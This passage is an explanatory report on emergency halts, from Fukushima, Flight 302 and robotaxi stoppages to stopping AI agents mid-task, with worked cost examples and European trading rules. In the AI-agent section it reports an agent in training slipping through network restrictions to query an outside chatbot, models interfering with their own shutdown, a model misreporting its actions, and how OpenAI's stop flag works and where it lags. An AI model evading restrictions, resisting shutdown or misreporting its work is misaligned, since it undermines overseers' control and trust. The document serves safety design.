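The Cabinet Secretariat's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from the Japanese government's inquiry, explains why the flood triggered the signal to close the condenser's valves. The circuit that monitored the condenser's pipes carried a current at all times, and a broken pipe would interrupt the current and make all four valves close. The flood cut the battery power, which also interrupted the current, so the circuit produced the same signal as it would for a burst pipe.

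Designers called this "failsafe" because the pipes carried steam from the reactor out through the containment wall. If one broke outside, radioactive steam would escape until the valves closed, and a detector without power could not give a warning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes isolation systems that follow the same principle. But closing the valves is safe only if the main danger is a leak. In many chemical plants the cooling-water valve fails open because overheating is the greater danger there, as it was at unit 1 that afternoon.

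The motors that moved the valves had their own power supplies, and a valve whose motor lost power stayed where it was, so how far each valve closed depended on the order in which water reached the electrical panels. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) concluded that the failsafe had closed an outer valve on each condenser. It could not establish the state of the inner valves on condenser A, the condenser that the operators later tried to use. The government inquiry thought the inner valves were nearly closed, but an inquiry by Japan's parliament denied that this was why the condenser failed to respond.

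The operators did not know that a power failure would close the valves, and the lamps showing the valves' positions had gone out. None of them had run the condenser before that day. At about 17:15, engineers estimated that the water would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour.

At 18:18 some lamps came back on and showed that both outer valves on condenser A were closed. The operators opened them but saw only a little steam. They feared that the tank was short of water and that the pipes might break, so they closed one valve again at 18:25. The tank had plenty of water. Managers in the emergency centres did not learn of the closure and still believed that the condenser was working. The operators reopened the valve at 21:30, after checking that the tank could last for hours without a refill.

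It was probably too late for the condenser to cool the reactor. Its tank was still about 65 percent full seven months later, so it could not have removed much heat after the tsunami. TEPCO, the plant's owner, has studied whether the condenser could have kept cooling the reactor if the operators had left the valve open at 18:25. If the inner valves were almost shut, the operators could not have opened them from the control room and would have had to enter the containment to open them by hand. The fuel melted, and an explosion wrecked the reactor building the next afternoon.

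Unit 1 never ran again. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable equipment that could keep a reactor cool after a loss of all AC power, and Japan brought in similar requirements in 2013. Operators now have a way to remove heat that does not depend on the plant's own power supply.

### Flight 302: cutting off the trim

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. It did this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS pushed the nose down twice.

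The crew then flipped two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This stopped the fault from moving the stabiliser. A timeline by BEA, the French air accident bureau, records a third nose-down command at 05:40:43 that had no effect.

But the stabiliser was still tilted the wrong way, and the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns to hold the nose up. The engines were also still at take-off thrust, so the aircraft kept gaining speed.

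The crew needed to tilt the stabiliser back, an adjustment called trimming. Pilots normally trim with thumb switches that run the electric motor, but the cutout had disabled those switches too. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reported that only a hand-operated wheel was left.

On earlier 737s, one cutout switch disconnected the automatic trim commands and the other disconnected the pilots' thumb switches, so a crew could stop the automatic trim and still use the thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both, according to the encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. Boeing had in effect replaced an entry halt with a full halt. The older switches might not have saved the Flight 302 crew, however, because the checklist for earlier 737s also required pilots to flip both switches.

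The hand wheel was meant to work without the motor, but air pressing on the stabiliser made it too hard to turn. The pilots added to the load on the wheel by pulling on their columns. The load also grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so it is almost twice as large at 350 knots as at 250. Easing their pull for a few seconds would have made the wheel easier to turn, but would also have let the nose drop when they had little height to spare. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* describes both pilots pulling on the columns when the first officer asked whether he could try trimming manually.

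The flight recorder shows that two brief inputs from the thumb switches moved the stabiliser about two and a half minutes after the cutout, so the crew must have reconnected the motor. That also reconnected MCAS, which pushed the nose down again within seconds. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The US National Transportation Safety Board thought the crew had used the cutout switches too early. According to AIN (2022), it argued that if the pilots had first trimmed the nose up electrically, the forces would have stayed manageable even after the cutout. Boeing's instructions after an earlier MAX crash gave the steps in that order, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* points out. The Ethiopian final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, found that this guidance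 "did not have the intended effect". Both findings can be true, because the sequence would probably have worked but required pilots to undo most of the nose-down trim while the faulty program was still running and several alarms were going off.

The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, and pilots can overcome it by pulling on the column. The revised checklist makes electric trimming a separate step before the cutout.

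### Cruise: a car that moved again

A driverless car also needs a way to end a trip that has gone wrong. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the term *minimal-risk condition* for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane, which requires less driving but leaves it in traffic, or first pull over to the kerb, which is usually a safer place to wait.

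On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, summarised in Carrier Management (2024), the taxi slowed slightly, hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and came to a halt.

She was now under the car, and rescuers would have to free her. The car had to stay where it was to avoid hurting her further, but its software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles an hour.

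The manoeuvre could not have made anyone safer, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that a location error kept the software from recognising this. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

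Pulling over is still a reasonable response to many minor collisions. If a car waiting in its lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing another serious injury, and moving will certainly injure anyone underneath, the car should move only if the chance that somebody is there is below 1 in 1,000. That chance is probably below the threshold after a scrape with a parked van, but far above it after a collision with a pedestrian who has dropped out of the sensors' view. Cruise's software had the same weakness as a close-out that relies on a faulty position record.

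Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and GM told regulators that the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In notes on the company's investigation, Luu records the state's complaint that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise paid for the investigation. Smith (2024) cautions that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report, has Cruise and GM as clients. These ties are a bigger problem for the report's account of how executives dealt with regulators than for its account of the car's movements, which cameras recorded.

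### Waymo: many cautious stops at once

Keeping a car still protects anyone underneath it but can endanger people elsewhere if the car blocks the road. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had roughly 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

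Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said, as quoted by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals but also sent a "concentrated spike" of requests. Staff fell behind, and cars stood waiting for answers.

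Each stop lowered the risk of a collision at that junction, but some of the stopped cars obstructed emergency vehicles. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's review of city records, says one robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. It also reports almost 1,600 stops of at least two minutes and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand.

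As an invented example, suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On an ordinary evening, 1,000 cars send 300 requests an hour, and about five cars are standing still at any moment. In a power cut, each moving car sends 1.5 requests an hour, five times the usual rate. The staff cannot keep up, and the queue grows until about 200 cars are stuck, 40 times the usual number, each for about ten minutes. The queue then levels off because stuck cars send no new requests.

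To clear the streets, the cars had to leave the junctions and park. The cars waiting for an answer could not do this by themselves, and their requests all went to the same overloaded staff. Some also blocked each other. Stanford CIS pointed out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo stopped taking passengers at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over or return to the depot in waves. This was an entry halt for the whole fleet, since it prevented new trips but still let cars get off the road. If Waymo had done this earlier, fewer cars would have reached dark junctions.

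Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Waymo then updated its software so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews. San Francisco now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

### Robotaxi stoppages in 2026

The software update dealt with dark traffic lights, but other problems stopped groups of robotaxis in 2026. Police in Wuhan, China, said on 1 April that a "system malfunction" had halted more than 100 taxis run by the technology company Baidu. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out. One passenger saw a message on the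 screen that help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police did not explain the malfunction, so it is unclear whether the cars could still have driven to the side of the road.

*Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's holiday traffic on 4 July, and that some ran out of battery. A car with a flat battery cannot pull over even after the road clears.

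Heavy rain caused another stoppage in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). At least two cars still got stuck on flooded streets, and one blocked an intersection. But fewer cars were on the road than if Waymo had waited for the first failures.

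Waymo cannot solve this just by programming its cars to keep going. In May it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Taking cars off the road early avoids the choice between driving through deep water and blocking a street.

### How long there is to check

In all four cases, doing nothing carried a risk, and so did taking a recovery action based on a mistake.

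| Case | Danger of doing nothing | Danger of a mistaken recovery action | Time available to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima unit 1 | Fuel melts | Opening the valves releases steam through a broken pipe | About two and a half hours before engineers expected the water to reach the top of the fuel |
| Flight 302 | Aircraft dives | Reconnecting the motor lets MCAS push the nose down again | About three minutes |
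| Cruise | Another vehicle hits the stopped car | Pulling over drags the pedestrian | Several minutes, with the hazard lights on |
| Waymo | Stopped cars block emergency vehicles | A car drives into crossing traffic | Perhaps a minute at each junction |

At Fukushima and on flight 302, people needed controls that the stop could not disable, so that they could still reduce the danger. The Fukushima operators had time to look for broken pipes before opening the valves, but they needed valves that would open without the plant's normal power. The pilots of flight 302 had almost no time to investigate. They needed a trim control that was separate from MCAS and strong enough to work at high speed. The hand wheel was separate, but they reached a point where they could no longer turn it.

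An independent control would not have helped the pedestrian in San Francisco. The Cruise car could already move, and a second system using the same wrong description of the collision would also have dragged her. Someone had to look under the car before it moved. Waiting for that check would have done little harm, because the car was already beside the kerb.

The same wait does more harm when hundreds of cars need a person at once. A test of a single Waymo car would probably have counted a two-minute stop at a dark junction as safe. To find the problem, Waymo would have had to test the whole fleet with its normal number of remote staff and count the blocked streets. If there were too many, it could have hired more staff, let cars park without staff permission, or withdrawn some of the fleet sooner.

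## Halting an AI agent in the middle of its work

An AI agent acts by calling tools. A language model writes a request, such as an order for 40 filters. Other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. A halt can come between two steps or in the middle of one.

What a halted agent leaves behind depends on its job. An agent that pays bills may have paid half a batch of invoices. One that books travel may be holding hotel rooms that the hotel will charge for after midnight. One that was moving a customer database to a new system may have copied only 600,000 of a million records, which may leave neither system fit to use. The agent may also have started sub-agents to do parts of the job, and these can keep working after it stops. Its credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let it into other systems, stay valid until they expire or somebody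 revokes them.

### Twelve orders and a deadline

Suppose a company's purchasing agent has ordered $40,000 of goods from 12 suppliers. The company can cancel five of the orders, worth $18,000 in total, for free until 18:00. After that, those five suppliers will charge 15 percent of the price to take goods back, as the other seven already do. At 17:20 a buyer notices that the agent has been using an old stock list, and she uses the kill switch.

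If an AI agent has already placed 12 orders, a full halt prevents a thirteenth, but it also prevents cancellations. An entry halt blocks new orders and still permits cancellations. Automatic reversal, the equivalent of a forced close-out, cancels or returns all 12 orders. If the company needs some of the goods after all, it has to order them again, and express delivery adds 20 percent.

The table compares the costs in two cases. In the first, the company needs $15,000 worth of the goods, including $7,000 worth from the five cancellable orders. In the second, it needs none of the goods.

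| Design | Cost if it needs $15,000 of the goods | Cost if it needs none |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt until the next morning | $3,750 | $6,000 |
| Entry halt, buyer cancels the unwanted orders in time | $2,100 | $3,300 |
| Entry halt, nobody cancels | $3,750 | $6,000 |
| Automatic reversal | $6,300 | $3,300 |

Automatic reversal is the most expensive design when some of the agent's orders were right. When every order was wrong, it does as well as an attentive buyer without needing anyone on duty. At these prices, it costs less than an unattended halt only if the company needs less than about $7,700 of the goods.

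A short full halt also carries a different risk here than in a market. A trader who waits ten minutes risks a price move that could go either way, while the buyer's loss depends on how close the deadline is. She loses nothing by waiting ten minutes at 17:20, but if she starts waiting at 17:55, she misses the deadline and pays $1,650 more.

### A stop flag outside the agent

One way to halt an agent is to keep a record that it cannot change and have other software check that record before doing anything for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a system of this kind for its research computers in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the steps:

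1. A research job, such as a training run, registers with Control Room and receives an ID.
2. The job attaches this ID to every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
5. The engine refuses the job's next request.

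*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay comes from caching earlier permissions, which lets the system handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. An agent that places an order every ten seconds could place three more in 35 seconds.

OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers write the jobs' code and change it often, which makes it a poor place for a safeguard. The stop applies to the job's requests to any model, so it also covers sub-agents that share the job's ID. But the job's code keeps running. If a model had already written ten purchase orders and the code was sending them one at a time, cutting off the model would not stop the remaining orders.

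If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests. That is a reasonable choice for research jobs, but at a company with hundreds of purchasing agents, a similar outage would halt them all at once, regardless of their deadlines.

Control Room halts the model completely, which is practical for OpenAI because it uses Control Room on training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a policy of training frontier models with no live internet access. A training run in a sealed environment has no suppliers to pay or rooms to release, so the main loss from stopping it is time and computing power. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models that serve its customers.

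OpenAI can now cut off an experiment in 35 seconds, but somebody still has to decide to do it, and in one incident even an instant shutdown would have made no difference. In September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, and there was confusion about whether to end the run. It continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

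OpenAI already had a rule meant to prevent such delays. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Stopping when in doubt suits a sealed training run, but it suits the purchasing agent less well unless orders can still be cancelled during the halt.

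OpenAI described a milder halt for customers' long-running agents in July 2026. A monitor watches the whole course of the work and can pause the session, and the user then decides whether the agent should continue. If the monitor pauses the purchasing agent at 17:20 and the user is on a train until 18:30, the five orders become binding in the meantime. Alerts for this kind of agent should therefore include the next deadline.

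### Blocking tools and revoking credentials

An entry halt has to allow some tool calls. The natural place to enforce it is the software between the agent and its tools, which can block "place order" and still allow "cancel order".

A tool's name does not always show what it does. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies agents' tool calls by how far they can be undone. It warns that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, may call a function that does more. "Cancel order" can also do damage if it lets a faulty agent cancel orders that the company's staff placed. The software should therefore accept cancellations only for the 12 orders that this agent placed. Even with that limit, the agent could cancel an order for goods the company needs.

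Revoking credentials is blunter, but it works even if nobody can find the computer the agent is running on, and it is the right response if a thief has the passwords. But suppose the five suppliers accept cancellations only through the account that placed the order. If the company revokes all the agent's credentials at 17:20, it stops new orders but also prevents the buyer from cancelling existing ones. She would have to get five suppliers to issue new logins in 40 minutes.

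The half-copied database has the same problem, because finishing or reversing the move requires permission to write to both systems, and the agent's account may be the only one that has it. Revoking that account prevents the agent from damaging either copy further, but it also leaves the move unfinished and does not stop sub-agents that have their own credentials.

The company can avoid this by creating two sets of credentials before the agent starts: one that can order and pay, and one, kept by a person, that can only view and cancel orders. A halt then revokes only the first set. Where a supplier offers only one kind of login, the buyer needs her own account there with authority over the agent's orders. She should at least keep the right to view them, because otherwise she cannot tell whether an order sent at 17:19 went through.

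### Actions already under way

That last order is *in-flight work*, an action the agent has started but the other side has not yet confirmed. A halt can cut it off or let it finish.

Operators often stop an ordinary program by asking it to finish what it is doing, then terminating it by force if it is still running after a set time. For the purchasing agent, that time should be longer than its slowest single action. If a payment can take 20 seconds, 30 seconds is enough. The software in front of the tools should refuse new calls as soon as the stop is requested, because a faulty agent could otherwise use the 30 seconds to buy more. Forced termination then stops an agent that has frozen or ignores the request.

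Experiments with interrupted agents show why it is worth letting an action finish. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran each task in pairs, once normally and once with a fault. They then measured how often the agent recovered, counting only the pairs in which it had completed the normal run. Their faults were failures such as lost network replies, but terminating an agent before it receives a reply creates the same uncertainty. The table shows the results for two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four multi-step tasks:

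| When the fault struck | Recovery if the agent simply tried again | Recovery if it checked the outcome first |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything had changed | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation arrived | 43% | 75% |

If an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost, trying again can repeat the action, as when a firm sends a close-out order twice. Sah and colleagues describe an agent that charges a $1,200 subscription renewal twice because the first reply never arrived. Across all 12 of their test tasks, simple retries after a lost confirmation produced duplicates in 58 percent of the commercial models' runs.

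A more capable model doesn't necessarily recover better from lost confirmations. With simple retries, the two commercial models recovered in 21 percent of cases, and two much smaller open models recovered in 43 percent. The most helpful change was adding an *idempotency key*, a unique label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it. The commercial models recovered in 33 percent of cases when only some services recognised the keys, and in 97 percent, with no duplicates, when all of them did. The services were simulated, so real ones may be less reliable, but a company choosing suppliers for an automated buyer has good reason to ask whether they recognise these keys.

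Interruptions partway through a change were the hardest to repair. Checking first prevented failure in only one of the four tasks, in which the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. In another, the interrupted operation left behind a lock file, which keeps other programs out, and the next command failed because the file was still there. Sah and colleagues concluded that seeing a system's state is not enough unless repairs are also permitted. A full halt that leaves monitoring on but blocks every tool lets the buyer or engineer see a problem but not repair it.

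For most work, the halt should wait until the agent finishes its current action. An upload of customer data to a stranger is an exception and should be stopped partway, because a partial leak is better than a complete one.

### Sagas

Waiting for one action to finish doesn't help with a job that has many. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle long database jobs that could fail in the middle. They called it a *saga*. It divides the job into steps that each take effect separately, and pairs every step with a compensating action, which is a new action that cancels the effect of a completed one. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ have succeeded and T₄ fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

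T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to language-model agents, using a trip to Germany as an example. The agents have to book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. It works backwards because later bookings depend on earlier ones. Afterwards, the agents replan the affected part of the trip.

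A saga gives the operator of a halted agent a list of what the agent has done and how to reverse each step. For the purchasing agent, the list would contain 12 orders, five of which can be cancelled before a deadline and seven returned for a fee. The operator must be able to reach the list after the agent stops.

A full halt can also interrupt a saga while it is undoing earlier steps. If the halt arrives after the system has cancelled the train but before it has cancelled the Berlin hotel, the traveller has a flight, a room in Berlin and no way to get to Cologne. If the saga treats a halt as a failed step, the system starts cancelling everything, even when the supervisor only wanted time to think. A designer should therefore decide separately what a halt does to forward steps and what it does to compensating actions that have already begun.

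Compensation also rarely puts everything back as it was. The airline keeps its fee. Other people may act on a completed step before the system reverses it, as when a supplier cuts a sheet of steel to the size that the agent ordered. Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action can put that state back without another person's help.
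- No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

Sent emails and leaked data both fail the last condition, even if the sender can delete the email from the server. An apology or a new password may limit the harm, but the recipient still knows what the message contained.

Such actions are common among the tools that agents use. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools and put 203 of them above the lowest class, which covers actions such as reading data. They put 115 of those 203 in the class that is hardest to undo. These ratings are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 tools with an AI assistant's help and agreed with the draft on 75. He rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than the draft had, and six as easier.

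They also found that restoring a perfect backup can erase later work. In their tests, this happened when a second writer changed a file after the agent had edited it. Merging the old version with the later changes worked when the two had edited separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. A long halt makes this problem worse because colleagues keep building on whatever the agent left.

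### Undo systems for language-model agents

Research on undoing agents' actions has grown quickly since 2025, but much of it concerns the agent's own memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, counts only 27 that offer any way to roll back and describes reversing effects on the outside world as even rarer.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always return an agent to an earlier state of belief by deleting the later text, but can only partly reverse its effects on the world. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user restore an agent's whole long-term memory to an earlier version and leaves outside services to the application. Restoring the memory alone can create a new fault. An agent that returns to the moment before it paid an invoice has no memory of the payment and may pay again, so the record of payments has to survive the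 rollback.

*CoAgent* (2026) builds an undo function into each tool. The tool's first part saves whatever a reversal would need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state until the work becomes final. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the structure and every row, because nobody could reconstruct them afterwards. CoAgent marks outside emails and payments as unrecoverable and holds them until every agent ahead in the queue has made its work final.

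Holding back the unrecoverable steps leaves less to resolve after a halt. If the purchasing agent had drafted all 12 orders and sent them only after the buyer's approval, a halt at 17:20 might have left 12 drafts and no commitments. Waiting for approval delays the orders, which matters if a supplier is about to run out of stock.

STRATUS uses agents to repair faults in cloud services and a separate agent to undo repairs. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS groups repairs into limited batches and saves the state before each one. The undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, with the latest on top, and a severity score determines whether STRATUS keeps or reverses a batch. The advantage is that the agent that made the mistake doesn't have to fix it. But a single score can miss damage it doesn't measure, and *POLAR* objects that people can review the rollback only after it has run.

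Chang and Geng tested their system, SagaLLM, in March 2025 on four scheduling problems, alongside four language models working alone. In one problem, three friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident triples journey times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a plan in which the driver, Pat, left for the airport just after 1:00, although he had already arrived there by 12:40. SagaLLM avoided such errors by keeping a permanent log of completed actions outside the model. The tests support keeping a log, but they don't show how often real cancellations would work, because they only involved making plans and Chang and Geng report no success rates.

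Evidence from real use is generally limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers STRATUS, found that support for such practices came mainly from code repositories and test systems, and that only one study examined agent applications in production.

### Who should clean up

At 17:20 the agent itself (with fewer permissions), a fixed routine, or the buyer could cancel the unwanted orders. As with a faulty trading program, the company's choice depends on what went wrong.

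A suspect agent should not judge which of its actions reduce exposure, even though it has the most information about why it placed each order. If its only fault was the old stock list, it could read the new one and pick out the unwanted orders in seconds, but the buyer may not know yet that the list was the only fault. Models in tests have also sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, as Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reported.

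The agent's account of what it did may also be wrong. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The list of orders should therefore come from the suppliers.

The agent can still contribute without acting. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can request a rollback through a tool that accepts only a reason, and the request cannot change anything by itself. Similarly, a halted purchasing agent could propose which orders to cancel and why, while the buyer checks the proposals against the new stock list and sends the cancellations from her own account.

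A fixed routine is fast and cannot reason its way to a bad decision, but it does not take account of what the company needs. It is therefore best suited to actions that cost little if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose that at 17:55, if the buyer has not responded, the routine cancels the five orders that are free to cancel and leaves the other seven alone. If the company needs $15,000 of the goods, it then has to reorder $7,000 of them by express and return the unwanted goods from the other seven orders, for a total cost of $3,500. If it needs none, the cost is $3,300. In the first case, the routine costs less than either an unattended halt or reversing all 12 orders. In the second, it costs the same as reversing them all and $2,700 less than the unattended halt.

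*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows a similar default, in which the system can roll back with compensating actions if nobody makes a decision in time. This default would be bad if a missing part could stop a factory the next morning. The company should mark orders for such parts in advance so that the routine leaves them alone.

The buyer makes the best decisions if she has time. At four minutes an order, she can review the five cancellable ones in 20 minutes and finish at 17:40. If the company halts 50 such agents at once, 250 orders need review before 18:00, which would take 25 people the full 40 minutes. A company that runs that many agents can have its routine sort the orders by deadline and value, so the few people available see the expensive ones first.

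## What laws and supervisors require of a halt

Most laws and proposals on kill switches require a company to be able to stop its system but let the company decide what happens to its remaining commitments. European rules for algorithmic trading firms also require another way to manage open positions.

### Cancelling orders in Europe

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms whose algorithms send orders to trading venues. Article 12 requires each such firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all of its venues.

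It is narrower than the kill switches at CME and CFE because it doesn't cover new orders. If the firm in the earlier example cancelled its program's order to buy 50 contracts and did nothing else, the program could send the same order again a second later. Article 14 deals separately with shutting the program down.

The words "any or all" let a firm choose which orders to cancel. It could build a tool that cancels the order to buy 50 contracts but keeps the stop order protecting the 100 it already holds, whereas CME's switch would cancel both. Article 12 also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The firm can use this information to cancel one program's orders and leave the rest, but it would have to add its own labels to identify the orders that protect a position.

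### Managing the position afterwards

Article 14 requires a firm to have a business continuity plan and to review and test it every year. The plan must include a policy for using the kill functionality, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm where appropriate, and "alternative arrangements for the investment firm to manage outstanding orders and positions".

If a firm can sell its 100 contracts only through the system it has just shut down, it has no alternative arrangement. A large firm might need a separate trading system on another network. A small firm could probably rely on a clearing firm that has agreed to take orders by phone, because the plan only has to suit the nature, scale and complexity of the business.

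The more natural reading of Article 14 is that the alternative arrangements must also work after a halt the firm itself chooses, because the same list covers the kill functionality and shutdowns. A firm could still object that the article is only about disasters, such as losing a data centre.

Managing a position can mean selling the contracts, hedging them or keeping them. The firm may also use a full halt, as long as somebody can access the position another way. CME Group proposed something close to this to the CFTC.

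Article 14 also requires that a firm be able to shut down its algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions", which limits forced close-outs. Selling 100 index futures would be unlikely to disrupt the market, but selling $4.6 billion of unwanted shares within minutes, as Knight could have tried to do, might well do so. A sudden stop can also be disorderly if the firm supplies most of the prices in a thinly traded share.

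The European Commission lists "an orderly withdrawal from the market" among the ways a firm may respond to an alert. The phrase could mean sending no more orders, closing positions gradually, or both.

Article 17 also requires firms to be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time and to compare their own logs with information from venues, brokers and clearing firms. They must make this comparison in real time when the others supply their information in real time. FIA only recommends such a check.

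### When a limit blocks the exit

In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, gave supervisors more detailed, non-binding advice in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. After a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators had reviewed the checks that firms make before sending orders. The briefing followed that review.

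ESMA expects every order to pass these checks and makes no exception for orders that reduce a position. Some of the checks must be "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override alone. ESMA also expects firms to stop traders from getting around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

Suppose a firm has a hard block on orders of more than 50 contracts, and after a halt a trader tries to sell all 100 in one order. The block rejects the order, and she may not split it into two orders of 50. Article 15 of the regulation lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if its risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. If verification and authorisation take ten minutes and the index falls 10 points in that time, the delay costs $50,000.

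The firm can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a higher limit for closing orders, with its risk and compliance staff involved, as ESMA advises for any change to a hard block. The higher limit should apply only if an independent record confirms the position.

ESMA's advice on kill switches is mostly about control. A firm that uses somebody else's algorithm should be able to suspend or terminate it without the provider's consent. A firm that changes its kill-switch logic should consider testing the algorithm again. ESMA gives no advice on positions that remain open after a kill switch is used.

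In the briefing, ESMA also asks firms to allow for the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design their order checks, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A firm's compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work, so the firm has to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. That explanation may help a supervisor decide whether to use the kill switch, but it doesn't help with selling positions after the halt.

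### Which rules apply in the UK

The UK kept its own copy of Regulation 2017/589 when it left the EU, and Articles 12 and 14 of that copy contain the requirements described above. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys advises that firms trading by algorithm must follow the UK copy, including Article 12, alongside rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

The copy still appears to be in force, because the FCA was consulting in autumn 2026 on removing a record-keeping detail about short sales from it, according to National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*. The government's legislation website does not include changes that the regulators make themselves, so firms would need to check with the regulators for other amendments.

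Banks and the largest investment firms also answer to the PRA. In its 2018 statement, the PRA expects firms to have a plan for outstanding orders and a written procedure that names who may restart trading and what they should consider first. It also expects firms to test how quickly the switch works. These expectations extend to some trading in unregulated instruments, such as currencies for immediate delivery.

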